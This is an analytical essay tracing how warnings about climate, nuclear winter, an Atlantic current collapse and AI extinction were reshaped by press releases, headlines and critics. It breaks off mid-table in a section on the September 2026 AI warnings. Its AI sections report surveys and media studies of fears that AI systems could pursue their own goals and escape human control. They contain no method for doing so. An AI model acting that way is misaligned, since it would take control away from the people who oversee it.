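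False balance about the causes of warming has since become rare in large newspapers. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, studied coverage from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of 2,662 sampled articles that discussed the causes of climate change, 90% gave the consensus view, about 6% were falsely balanced, and 4% denied or minimised the human role.

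The two studies are not strictly comparable. The later one included letters and editorials and left out the Los Angeles Times and The Wall Street Journal, which together supplied 30% of the articles in the earlier search. But these differences are probably too small to explain a drop from 53% to 6%. Other researchers have continued to cite the 2004 paper, 808 times between 2016 and early 2021, often as evidence that the problem continues. Like the harvest warning on the platform, the finding is now repeated without the dates it applies to.

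McAllister and colleagues found significantly less accurate coverage in a few conservative newspapers: Canada's National Post, Australia's Daily Telegraph and Sunday Telegraph, and Britain's Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday. In other outlets, the imbalance is now in coverage of policy rather than science. The sociologist Rachel Wetts studied which press releases on climate change got into three large US newspapers, and found that opponents of climate action received about twice as much coverage as supporters. According to Courthouse News, the papers picked up about 16% of releases from business coalitions and trade groups, and 2.9% of those from groups focused on science and technology. Wetts calls this false balance in Popular Science's *Major news outlets are handing the mic to big business on climate*. That stretches the term, since a trade group can accept the science and still oppose a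 carbon tax, but the disparity does mean that readers hear relatively little from the people who study the danger.

British newspapers show a similar change. *Climate science scepticism disappearing from UK newspapers*, a release from the nonprofit Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, reports that doubt about the science has faded, but that right-leaning papers seldom mention what it would cost not to cut emissions. Press Gazette reported that James Painter of the Reuters Institute found more than 300 articles from 2024 that used "net zero" at least three times, including in the headline, without mentioning climate change or a similar term. Readers of those articles learned about a cost but not about the danger it was meant to reduce.

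### Attacks that come mostly from one side

Critics may also change the scientific consensus itself. Freudenburg and Muselli (2010) argued in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* that when industry groups attack every finding that makes a hazard look serious, and nobody attacks reassuring findings as hard, weak reassuring findings survive while weak alarming ones do not. Scientists who try to be fair to both sides then end up with an estimate that is too mild, even if none of them is biased.

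The idea came from research by Hirt on logging in US public forests. The timber industry hired experts to dispute any study that suggested cutting fewer trees, while optimistic studies met little opposition. The accepted estimates of how much logging the forests could sustain were more than twice what later researchers considered credible.

If the same thing happened in climate science, new findings should usually be worse than the consensus at the time. Freudenburg and Muselli looked for such findings in the four newspapers that Boykoff and Boykoff had studied. They reasoned that newspapers that gave doubters so much space would, if anything, favour reassuring results. They collected 137 news stories about new climate research from the two hottest and two coldest months of each year studied (1998 to 2002, and 2008), and compared each with the scientific consensus. The new findings were worse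 than the consensus in 117 stories, about the same in 15 and milder in five.

The main weakness is the selection of stories. Newspapers favour bad news, and "worse than scientists thought" makes a better headline than "as expected". Freudenburg and Muselli explain that specialist science reporters usually wrote these stories and quoted other scientists, while the think-tank critics appeared mainly in policy stories. The stories they used may therefore have lacked the bias towards doubters that was supposed to make their test strict.

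Selection would have to be very strong to produce the whole result, though. If new findings were worse than expected as often as they were milder, the newspapers would have had to be 23 times as likely to report the worse ones. Part of the gap may come from the coding. Of the stories, 97 were about the implications of warming, such as the threat to a species, and a newly discovered kind of damage can easily count as "worse than thought" even if the overall forecast was right. The study makes it hard to believe that the consensus was greatly exaggerated. It is weaker evidence that the consensus was too mild, and it did not test whether one-sided attacks were the cause.

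### Organised doubt

Some of the attacks were planned. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a proposal, leaked to the press in 1998, by people from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations who had met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. The group wanted to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. It would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

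The tobacco industry had done something similar when it funded a research centre that helped to produce many papers questioning the dangers of smoking. Opponents of climate policy relied less on scientific journals. Freudenburg and Muselli cite a study of 141 English-language books sceptical of environmental problems, which found that in 130 cases a conservative think tank had published the book, employed its author, or both. Opponents also attacked leading scientists personally and, as Lewandowsky and Oreskes (2016) describe, repeated for nearly a decade that global warming had "stopped" while many indicators showed that it was continuing. Research on nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, also drew organised attacks.

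Demanding certainty may be the most effective of these tactics, because it requires no false statement. Most scientific papers end by calling for further research, so a government that may act only when no further research is needed can wait indefinitely. Freudenburg and two other colleagues named such reasoning "Scientific Certainty" Argumentation Methods, or SCAMs. In 2002, for example, the George W. Bush administration cited "numerous uncertainties" when it called for a decade of research before the government went beyond voluntary measures.

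People can play down an honest warning by using its own qualifiers. Someone who wanted to delay action on the harvest study could accurately quote "in one model", ask for a second model, and then ask for a third. The 10% figure is just as useful to them, because a 10% chance of failure is easily confused with scientists being unsure of their estimate. More research could make scientists more confident that the chance is 10%, but it would not remove the chance itself, so a government that waited to be certain of failure would not act until the harvests had failed.

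Critics have often quoted the climate scientist Stephen Schneider as urging colleagues to "offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts, but they left out his qualifiers. In the full passage, Schneider first says that scientists are bound to include every doubt and caveat, then describes the pressure to win media coverage, and ends by hoping that scientists can be both effective and honest.

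Documents like the 1998 plan show what their backers intended, but not how much they achieved. American newspapers had turned to balanced coverage eight years earlier, so the plan cannot have caused that change, though earlier lobbying may have contributed. Asking for better evidence is a normal part of science, but it becomes suspect when the same people accept reassuring findings without asking for any.

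### News about the risks of AI

Researchers have less evidence on AI because they can't compare predictions of an AI catastrophe with outcomes, but they can count which risks the news covers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, started with 178,172 links to English-language articles about AI in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They could download only 31,252, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and summarised each harm. It then sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published lists of AI risks. Its choices agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

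The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned three of the seven categories. An article could fall into several.

| Country | Articles | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | System safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37% | 31% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 37% | 38% | 19% |
| India | 1,255 | 29% | 35% | 15% |
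| Australia | 561 | 35% | 39% | 14% |
| Israel | 266 | 25% | 35% | 21% |
| South Africa | 206 | 45% | 33% | 18% |

None of these columns measures catastrophic risk. The last one, safety, comes closest because it includes AI systems that pursue their own goals or have dangerous capabilities, but it also includes chatbots that make mistakes and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. AI-assisted biological weapons fall under malicious use, along with plagiarism and scams. Across all six countries, the safety category appears in 19% of the articles that describe harm and in under 8% of all articles downloaded. Stories about machines escaping human control must be an even smaller share. Allaham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the narrower subcategories when it sorted the harms, so it should be possible to count the catastrophic ones separately.

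The differences between countries are statistically significant for every category except privacy and security, but some may instead reflect differences between newspapers. The Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the South African articles and The Jerusalem Post 71% of the Israeli ones.

In the United States, outlets on the right devoted more of their articles to malicious use (43%) and to discrimination and toxic content (36%) than other outlets did. They reported risks such as the government using AI to rid the internet of conservative ideas. They gave less space to social, economic and environmental harm (26%) than outlets on the left (37%) or centre-right (40%).

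The same category could also include very different warnings. In Allaham and colleagues' examples for system safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning outlets wrote about guardrails that users could easily break. This contrast rests on selected examples, and the right-leaning group is small, with about 460 articles, over half of them from the websites Hot Air and NewsBusters. If the contrast held in a larger sample, American readers on the left would be getting milder warnings about AI than readers on the right, the reverse of the usual pattern for climate change. The articles end in October 2024, so they do not cover the AI extinction warnings of September 2026 or the political and commercial dismissals that followed.

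### From coverage to readers

A warning can also fade because newsrooms stop repeating it. World coverage of climate change fell by 14% in 2025, the third-warmest year on record, according to CU Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*, by the campaign group Media Matters, found a steeper fall on the American networks ABC, CBS and NBC. Their coverage totalled 8 hours and 25 minutes, 35% less than in 2024 and little more than a third of the 23 hours in 2022.

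These figures show that attention to climate change fell, but like other measures of amplification, they don't show how much attention it deserved. The 19% figure for AI has the same limit.

Counts of articles don't measure what readers believed, either. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), an earlier post on the blog that criticised Boykoff and Boykoff, points out that surveys had repeatedly shown Americans accepting the scientific consensus despite the balanced coverage. But people can accept the consensus without worrying much about it. In a 2006 survey that Freudenburg and Muselli cite, 19% of Americans said they worried a great deal about global warming, the lowest figure in 15 countries, compared with 66% of Japanese. False balance might have lowered the American figure, but so might the importance of the US coal industry or many other national differences.

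An experiment can isolate the effect of the wording. In *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science*, Corbett and Durfee (2004) randomly gave 209 people different versions of a news story about global warming, some with added controversy, some with added scientific context and some with both. Readers' certainty about global warming differed significantly between versions. But each person read only one story, while regular readers of the four American newspapers had seen balanced stories for more than a decade.

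## Case histories of five warnings that changed as they spread

Most studies of distorted warnings examine a single step, such as the one from press release to news story. A case history follows one warning for years, so it can also cover scientists revising their estimates, opponents quoting old headlines, and predicted dates passing without a disaster. The five warnings in this section, about climate, nuclear war and AI, are documented well enough to trace this way, and in three of them the main change was to a date.

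### Global cooling in the 1970s

In 1963 the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell used records from nearly 200 weather stations to show that the world had warmed from the 1880s until about 1940 and had cooled since. By the early 1970s researchers widely accepted the cooling but could not explain it. Later data showed that it had occurred mostly in the Northern Hemisphere.

Two lines of research raised the possibility of worse cooling. One concerned aerosols, the dust and other fine particles that human activity puts into the air. In 1971, Rasool and Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in aerosols, "which cannot be ruled out as a possibility", might be enough to trigger an ice age. The other concerned slow changes in the Earth's orbit, which set the timing of ice ages. In 1976, Hays and colleagues forecast that ice would spread across the Northern Hemisphere over the next several thousand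 years, but stated that their forecast left out human influences such as burning fossil fuels.

Magazines made the ice age sound closer. Science Digest told readers in 1973 to "Brace yourself for another Ice Age", although the article explained that no one then alive would see it. Time reported in 1974 that strange weather might be "the harbinger of another ice age", but the only scientist it named who made any forecast thought the cooling might be temporary. Newsweek's "The cooling world", from 1975, became the most famous of these stories. It described an almost unanimous view that cooling would reduce harvests for the rest of the century, but none of the four scientists it quoted by name had offered a forecast. It also discussed spreading soot on the Arctic ice to melt it.

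*The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) searched journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 about the climate of the coming decades or century. It found 7 that pointed to cooling, 44 to warming and 20 that were neutral. By 1983 other researchers had cited the cooling papers 325 times and the warming papers 2,043 times.

The count has weaknesses. Many of the papers made no forecast, and Peterson and colleagues classed a paper as "warming" even if it only estimated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. They also added papers they found through reference lists, so nobody can fully reproduce the search. But they would have to have missed dozens of cooling papers for the two sides to be level. Other evidence supports their finding. In a 1977 survey, 24 eminent climatologists tended to expect slight warming, and in 1979 a panel of the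 US National Research Council wrote a report on carbon dioxide and climate that did not mention cooling.

Journalists disagreed too. In 1975 The New York Times ran one story headlined "major cooling may be ahead" and another headlined "Warming trend seen in climate". Peterson and colleagues counted papers but not news stories, so they cannot say what share of the coverage predicted cooling. They suggest that the severe winters of the early 1970s gave reporters a reason to write about cold, and that there was no similar weather to prompt stories about carbon dioxide.

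The bigger distortion came decades later, when critics of climate policy began to claim that scientists in the 1970s had agreed an ice age was imminent. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board in The Washington Post. In his version, the present warm period "should be drawing to an end", leading into the next glacial age. He left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, in which the board called it possible, or even likely, that people had already set the climate on a different path. Senator James Inhofe later repeated the shortened quotation in the Senate.

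After the magazines exaggerated the danger of global cooling, Schlesinger and Inhofe exaggerated how many scientists had believed in it. Their version was more useful in an argument about global warming because it implied that climate scientists had already been wrong once. Corrections have not stopped people from repeating it. *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth* (Kirtley, 2018), published ten years after the count of papers, describes the tricks people used to keep the story in circulation.

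### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated what smoke from burning cities would do to the climate. In many of their simulated nuclear wars of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land fell to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, if aimed at cities, could bring months of frost in summer. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, and they wrote that this simplification made the results uncertain.

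The paper came out in Science on 23 December 1983. Most of the people who would ever hear of its findings already had, because Sagan had described them on 30 October in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers and had a circulation of more than 20 million. A public conference in Washington followed the next day. In a companion paper in Science, a group of biologists wrote that human extinction could not be excluded. In Parade, Sagan made the slightly stronger claim that it was a real possibility.

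Sagan therefore did the work of press office, newsroom and campaigner himself. Critics objected that he had gone to the public before other scientists could read the paper. But about 100 scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting that April, and Sagan thought people had a right to know quickly if their governments' war plans could destroy them.

The estimate soon became milder. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had worked on aerosols in 1971, used a three-dimensional model in which winds moved the smoke, rain washed some of it out and the oceans supplied heat. They wrote in Foreign Affairs in 1986 that the original apocalyptic conclusions had a "vanishingly low" probability. They still expected enough cooling to threaten harvests, so the war could starve people in countries that no bomb had hit. But their result became known as "nuclear autumn", a name that suggests chilly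 weather rather than famine.

Political opponents had a strong motive to attack the nuclear winter theory. If it was right, a country that launched a successful first strike might destroy itself even if the enemy never fired back, and large arsenals made little sense. Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, stressed the uncertainties. Russell Seitz argued in The National Interest in 1986 that the theory was politics presented as science. Sagan gave the critics an example in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could damage farming across much of Asia. The smoke darkened the Gulf but did not rise high enough to spread further, and he later acknowledged the mistake.

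More recent models have brought back much of the original warning. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in Nature Food in 2022 that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated fires after a regional war and found that far less would, with little effect on the world's climate. Robock's group replied that the simulated city contained too little flammable material.

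Few people have followed the changing estimates. Paul Ingram of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveyed people in the United Kingdom and the United States in January 2023. Only 3.2% of the British and 7.5% of the Americans said they knew much about nuclear winter from current media or culture. Slightly more, 5.4% and 9%, said they knew about it from the 1980s. Press coverage had faded when the estimates fell, and it mostly did not return when they rose again. This fits Downs's account of fading interest better than any theory in which attention follows the evidence.

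### Twelve years to save the climate

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on what it would take to limit global warming to 1.5°C. At the current rate of warming, the panel expected the world to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. In the scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Neither use of 2030 implies that a catastrophe begins that year or that cutting emissions becomes pointless afterwards.

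The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Many people understood the 12 years as the time left to make the 45% cut. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, instead trace the number to the warming forecast, which gave a range of 2030 to 2052. That was 12 to 34 years from 2018, so on their account the slogan gave only the lower end of the range.

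The slogan's accuracy depends on which origin one accepts. It is a fair summary of the emissions scenarios if one adds that it applies to a single temperature target and that missing the target by a little is much better than missing it by a lot. As a summary of the warming forecast, it presents the earliest likely date as the only one. Wagner and Samaras call the deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right" in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*

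Further retelling changed the event as well as the date. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". She kept the condition but presented the deadline as the end of the world instead of the date for a cut in emissions. She later mocked people who had taken her literally.

Scientists had used the language of deadlines too. In a release from the University of Oxford, the oceanographer Henk Dijkstra says there are "strict deadlines for taking climate action". Dijkstra and his colleagues defined the deadline as the latest year in which countries could start cutting emissions sharply and still meet a given target. According to the release, the deadline for 1.5°C had already passed unless governments took radical action. A reader who missed the definition could easily conclude that it was too late to act.

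Asayama and colleagues object to deadlines even when they are calculated correctly. They describe how "dangerous" climate change first became a temperature limit, then a carbon budget (the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before reaching that limit) and finally a countdown to the day the budget runs out. A countdown is easier to grasp than an amount of carbon dioxide, but politicians under pressure from a deadline may look for ways to extend it. They could let temperatures exceed the limit for a while and promise to bring them down later, or they could use solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet. Solar geoengineering would hold the temperature down without cutting emissions, so it would have to continue indefinitely unless someone later removed the accumulated carbon dioxide from the air.

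Asayama and colleagues also worry that a declared emergency can serve as an excuse for authoritarian government, and that a single date pushes aside questions such as whether a policy is fair. They add that the message appeals mainly to people who are already concerned, and that others may stop believing climate scientists when the date passes without a visible disaster. Researchers have tested this last possibility in experiments. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan publicly instead of staying silent.

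The blog HotWhopper (2019) took the opposite view, arguing that large changes need planning, which requires dates. It cited research in which people responded better to near deadlines than to distant ones. It also argued that opponents would attack climate science whatever happened, and that governments would be to blame if the world missed a deadline.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate a deadline for action from a predicted date of catastrophe. "Nearly halve emissions by 2030" is a deadline for action, and HotWhopper's case for planning supports it. Loss of credibility is mainly a danger with predicted dates of catastrophe, because the effects of warming build up gradually and no particular year will look like the end. The argument about geoengineering applies to both, but it is a prediction about how politicians would behave, based on psychological research into how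 individuals borrow when they are short of money or time.

It is also unclear how much the slogan achieved. Asayama and colleagues write that the headlines "sparked" the Green New Deal proposal, the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. The timing does not fully support this, since Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the report. The headlines probably helped a movement that had already begun. The earlier dates in the report's warming forecast look realistic. Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, measured 2024 as the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, although the IPCC's limit refers to an average over many years.

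### An ocean current and the year 2025

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, is a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south in the deep ocean. Its collapse would cool northern Europe severely and shift tropical rainfall. In July 2023 the physicist Peter Ditlevsen and the statistician Susanne Ditlevsen, both at the University of Copenhagen, published an estimate of when the AMOC might collapse.

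Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, therefore used sea surface temperatures from one part of the North Atlantic, which go back to 1870, as a substitute. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the rise in the global average. They then looked for a sign that often appears before a system tips into a different state: it recovers more slowly from random disturbances, so its fluctuations grow. In their model the size of the fluctuations is

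variance = *σ*² / (4√(*A*|*λ*|))

where *σ* is the strength of the disturbances, *A* is a constant and |*λ*| is the remaining distance to the tipping point. When that distance shrinks to a quarter, the variance doubles. By measuring the variance, they could work out the distance. They assumed that it had been shrinking at a steady rate since 1924 and extended the line until it reached zero, in 2057.

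To see how far chance could have shifted this date, the Ditlevsens used the model to simulate 1,000 temperature records and repeated the calculation on each. In the published paper, the middle 95% of the resulting dates ran from 2025 to 2095. Only about one simulated record in forty gave a date before 2025. This interval assumes that the model is correct, and the Ditlevsens wrote that the real uncertainty was larger.

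The *Peer Review File* (the Ditlevsens' published correspondence with their anonymous referees) and a later correction show that the estimate changed several times.

| Version | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First manuscript | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| Revised manuscript | 2057 | 2021–2079 |
| Published paper, July 2023 | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| Corrected paper, August 2025 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
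| Corrected paper, subtracting global warming once instead of twice | 2123 | 2075–2288 |

One referee warned that giving the year 2057 suggested a precision that the data did not support and "invites misleading headlines". The Ditlevsens agreed and changed the abstract to "around mid-century". Their university's press office then put the year back. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Gloomy climate calculation* (2023), the currents "will shut down around the year 2060" if emissions continue, most likely in 2057.

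The publisher, Springer Nature, issued a more careful release, which appears in Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*. It used "could", cited the IPCC's contrary assessment and mentioned that the collapse might be partial. But it also gave the timing as "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095", which turned the ends of a statistical interval into firm limits. The Guardian used the earlier date in its headline, *Gulf Stream could collapse as early as 2025, study suggests* (Carrington, 2023), but kept "could" and "suggests" and noted beneath the headline that scientists disagreed about the analysis. Four days after the paper came out, the design magazine Domus published *Gulf Stream could disappear by 2025, with tremendous consequences for climate* (Brandoli, 2023), which described the collapse as "imminent, at worst in 2025 and at best in 2095".

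The paper's own wording had added to the confusion. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the paper's statement that a transition was "most likely to occur around 2025-2095", which a reader could reasonably take to mean that 2025 was among the most likely years. Susanne Ditlevsen told The Conversation that the press had misrepresented the interval and that a collapse as early as 2025 was "highly unlikely". She was also concerned about the name "Gulf Stream". Wind and the Earth's rotation drive the Gulf Stream itself, so it cannot collapse, and people who knew this might dismiss the whole warning. It also went largely unnoticed that the calculation gives a date for passing the tipping point, and that Peter Ditlevsen expected the shutdown itself to take some decades more.

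Other scientists disputed the estimate from the first day. Niklas Boers, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse*, accepted that the circulation had been losing stability but thought the data were far too uncertain to predict even the decade of a collapse. Jochem Marotzke said that the mathematics was solid, but that more comprehensive climate models did not show the kind of tipping the central equation assumes. Penny Holliday doubted that sea surface temperature is a reliable guide to the current. She added that researchers normally subtract global warming once, not twice. The last row of the table shows that subtracting it once moves the central estimate into the next century.

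Tim Lenton and Stefan Rahmstorf defended the study. Lenton praised its method and called the result alarming. Rahmstorf told Science Media Centre España that a single study was limited evidence, but that this one added to the signs that a tipping point was much closer than scientists had thought a few years earlier.

In an August 2025 *Author Correction*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) reported an error in their computer code. Fixing it made the central estimate eight years later and moved the start of the interval to 2037, so the interval no longer included the famous year, 2025.

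Coverage has since been alarming at times and reassuring at others. For *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) ran 34 climate models with extreme greenhouse gas levels and large inflows of fresh water, and found that a weakened circulation survived in every one. Carrington covered the study in the Guardian under the headline *Total collapse of vital Atlantic currents unlikely this century*. Stefan Rahmstorf (2025) complained in *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* that the paper's title and the press releases about it were confusing.

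In spring 2026 a study by Portmann and colleagues projected that the Atlantic circulation would weaken by 51% by 2100 under intermediate emissions, plus or minus 8 percentage points. The study gave extra weight to the models that best matched observations. Without that weighting, the models had projected a weakening of 32%, plus or minus 37 points. Channel 4 News reported that scientists put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown this century at over 50%. David Armstrong McKay, who checked the coverage in climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026), thinks reporters mixed up two similar numbers. The 51% is the expected weakening. Rahmstorf had separately told journalists that he considered an eventual shutdown more than 50% likely, which was his own judgement based on several studies. The Independent went further in one summary, calling collapse "almost inevitable", which the study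 did not show.

Armstrong McKay also points to a 2025 study that found the current would weaken by 54% over 90 years of extreme emissions, and that framed collapse as unlikely this century. About the same weakening can therefore produce a reassuring or a frightening headline, depending on whether the writer stresses how much of the current is left or where the trend is heading.

Scientists still cannot give a date for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. According to *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, direct measurements since the early 2000s show only a marginally significant decline, and the record is too short to separate human influence from natural variation. The circulation does not collapse abruptly this century in any of the models in the IPCC's latest assessment, but *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and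 reversibility* notes that the panel has lowered its confidence in this result. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found that the speed of warming matters more than the temperature. In their model, the circulation survived 5.5°C of slow warming but collapsed at about 2°C when carbon dioxide rose faster. Their paper appeared on 13 August 2026, and on 30 August BBC Science Focus ran an article by Kalvelage (2026), *A 'monster web' of ocean currents is set to collapse*, whose headline leaves out both the uncertainty and the conditions.

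### Half of AI researchers and a 10% chance of extinction

In 2022 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sent a survey to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. To keep the survey short, they gave some questions only to random subsets of respondents.

One such question was how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median of the 162 answers was 10%, so at least half of the respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

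Two versions of the result reached a wide audience in March 2023. In a talk called *The AI Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology told viewers that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we cannot control AI. They left out the alternative of permanent disempowerment and presented 162 answers as the view of AI researchers in general. Harris and Raskin then wrote an opinion piece in The New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They included disempowerment this time, but wrote that the survey had asked over 700 people and that half of "those surveyed" had given this answer. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers had said there was a 10% chance of a crash.

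The low response rate is a more serious problem than the size of the 162-person subset, which critics concentrated on, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to complete a survey about its dangers. The organisers chose the subset at random, and a sample of that size gives a reasonable idea of what all 738 respondents thought. The plane analogy also makes the estimates seem more reliable than they are, because AI researchers have nothing comparable to the records of millions of flights that engineers can draw on.

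The answers also depended heavily on the wording. The table shows the median answers in 2022 and in a larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

| What the question asked about | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 10% |
| The same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 5% |
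| The long-run effect of advanced AI being extremely bad, for example extinction | 5% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the median for it was twice as high in both years. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the pattern suggests that mentioning a specific mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. People also tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Someone citing the first question instead of the second could have reported, just as accurately, that half of AI researchers saw a chance of 5% or less.

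The 2023 survey drew 2,778 researchers from six leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The claim that "half" of researchers held this view was carelessly worded, but it was near the top of that range and so roughly held up in the larger sample. About 68% of respondents also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but this finding is hard to fit into an alarming headline and is rarely reported alongside the 10% figure.

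The results appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2025, when the answers were two years old and the technology had changed a great deal. The newest surveys use different questions. Severin Field, for example, reported in 2025 that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This figure is the share of experts who agreed with a statement, so it cannot be compared with a probability estimate.

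Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, accepts that the 2023 answers show serious concern among researchers, but stresses that they are neither a measured extinction rate nor a deadline the field has endorsed. Most of the questions had no time limit. Davila Montenegro worries that people will drop the "could" from a conditional warning, such as the September 2026 one about "the end of the decade", and repeat it as a date.

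### The trouble with famous cases

These five warnings are well known partly because people distorted them or fought over them, so they cannot show how often distortion happens. A warning that newspapers reported accurately, or ignored, rarely becomes the subject of a paper like Peterson and colleagues'. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose warnings before knowing how they spread, for example every paper published in a given year that gives a date or probability for a catastrophe, and then track what happened to each one.

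It is also hard to tell who made each change. The AMOC case is unusual because the journal published the referees' reports and the uncorrected paper, so anyone can see that the year 2057 was cut from the abstract and then reappeared in the press release. No equivalent record exists of what Newsweek's editors cut in 1975. Nobody can test what would have happened without the headlines, either. The school strikes might have grown as fast without "12 years", and nuclear winter might have been forgotten even if Thompson and Schneider had used a harsher term.

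The history of a warning is weak evidence about the danger itself. The year 2025 was a poor summary of the Ditlevsens' paper, but the AMOC may still collapse. Sagan launched the nuclear winter warning in a Sunday magazine, but that doesn't affect how much soot a burning city produces. Later evidence has clearly overtaken only one of the five fears, global cooling, and even that one did not rest on bad physics. Peterson and colleagues found that only two of the 71 papers they examined had mistaken a warming influence for a cooling one or the reverse. Aerosols do cool the planet, as Rasool and Schneider had said, but the warming from carbon dioxide turned out to be stronger.

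## The AI extinction warnings of September 2026 in the media

The idea that AI could wipe out humanity first became general news in 2023, through two open letters. In March, more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, called for a pause in the development of more powerful AI systems. At the end of May, researchers and executives signed a one-sentence letter asking world leaders to treat "the risk of extinction" from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Sam Altman, head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, signed it. Marcus did not, and asked the signatories who were building such systems, "why are you working on this at all?" The letter gave no probability or date, so journalists had few qualifiers to leave out.

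*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, lists more warnings that followed. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI with a public warning in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma did the same at Anthropic in February 2026. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. None of these warnings drew as much attention as one from a little-known researcher in September 2026.

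### Eight days in September

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

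The most quoted part of Coxon's thread described other people's views. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted in private that they were afraid.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied the same evening. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes a colleague, Samuel Marks, who referred to extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Another colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account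 "broadly accurate".

These statements sound alike, but they differ in whose belief they describe, how likely the disaster is and when it might come.

| Statement | Whose belief | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
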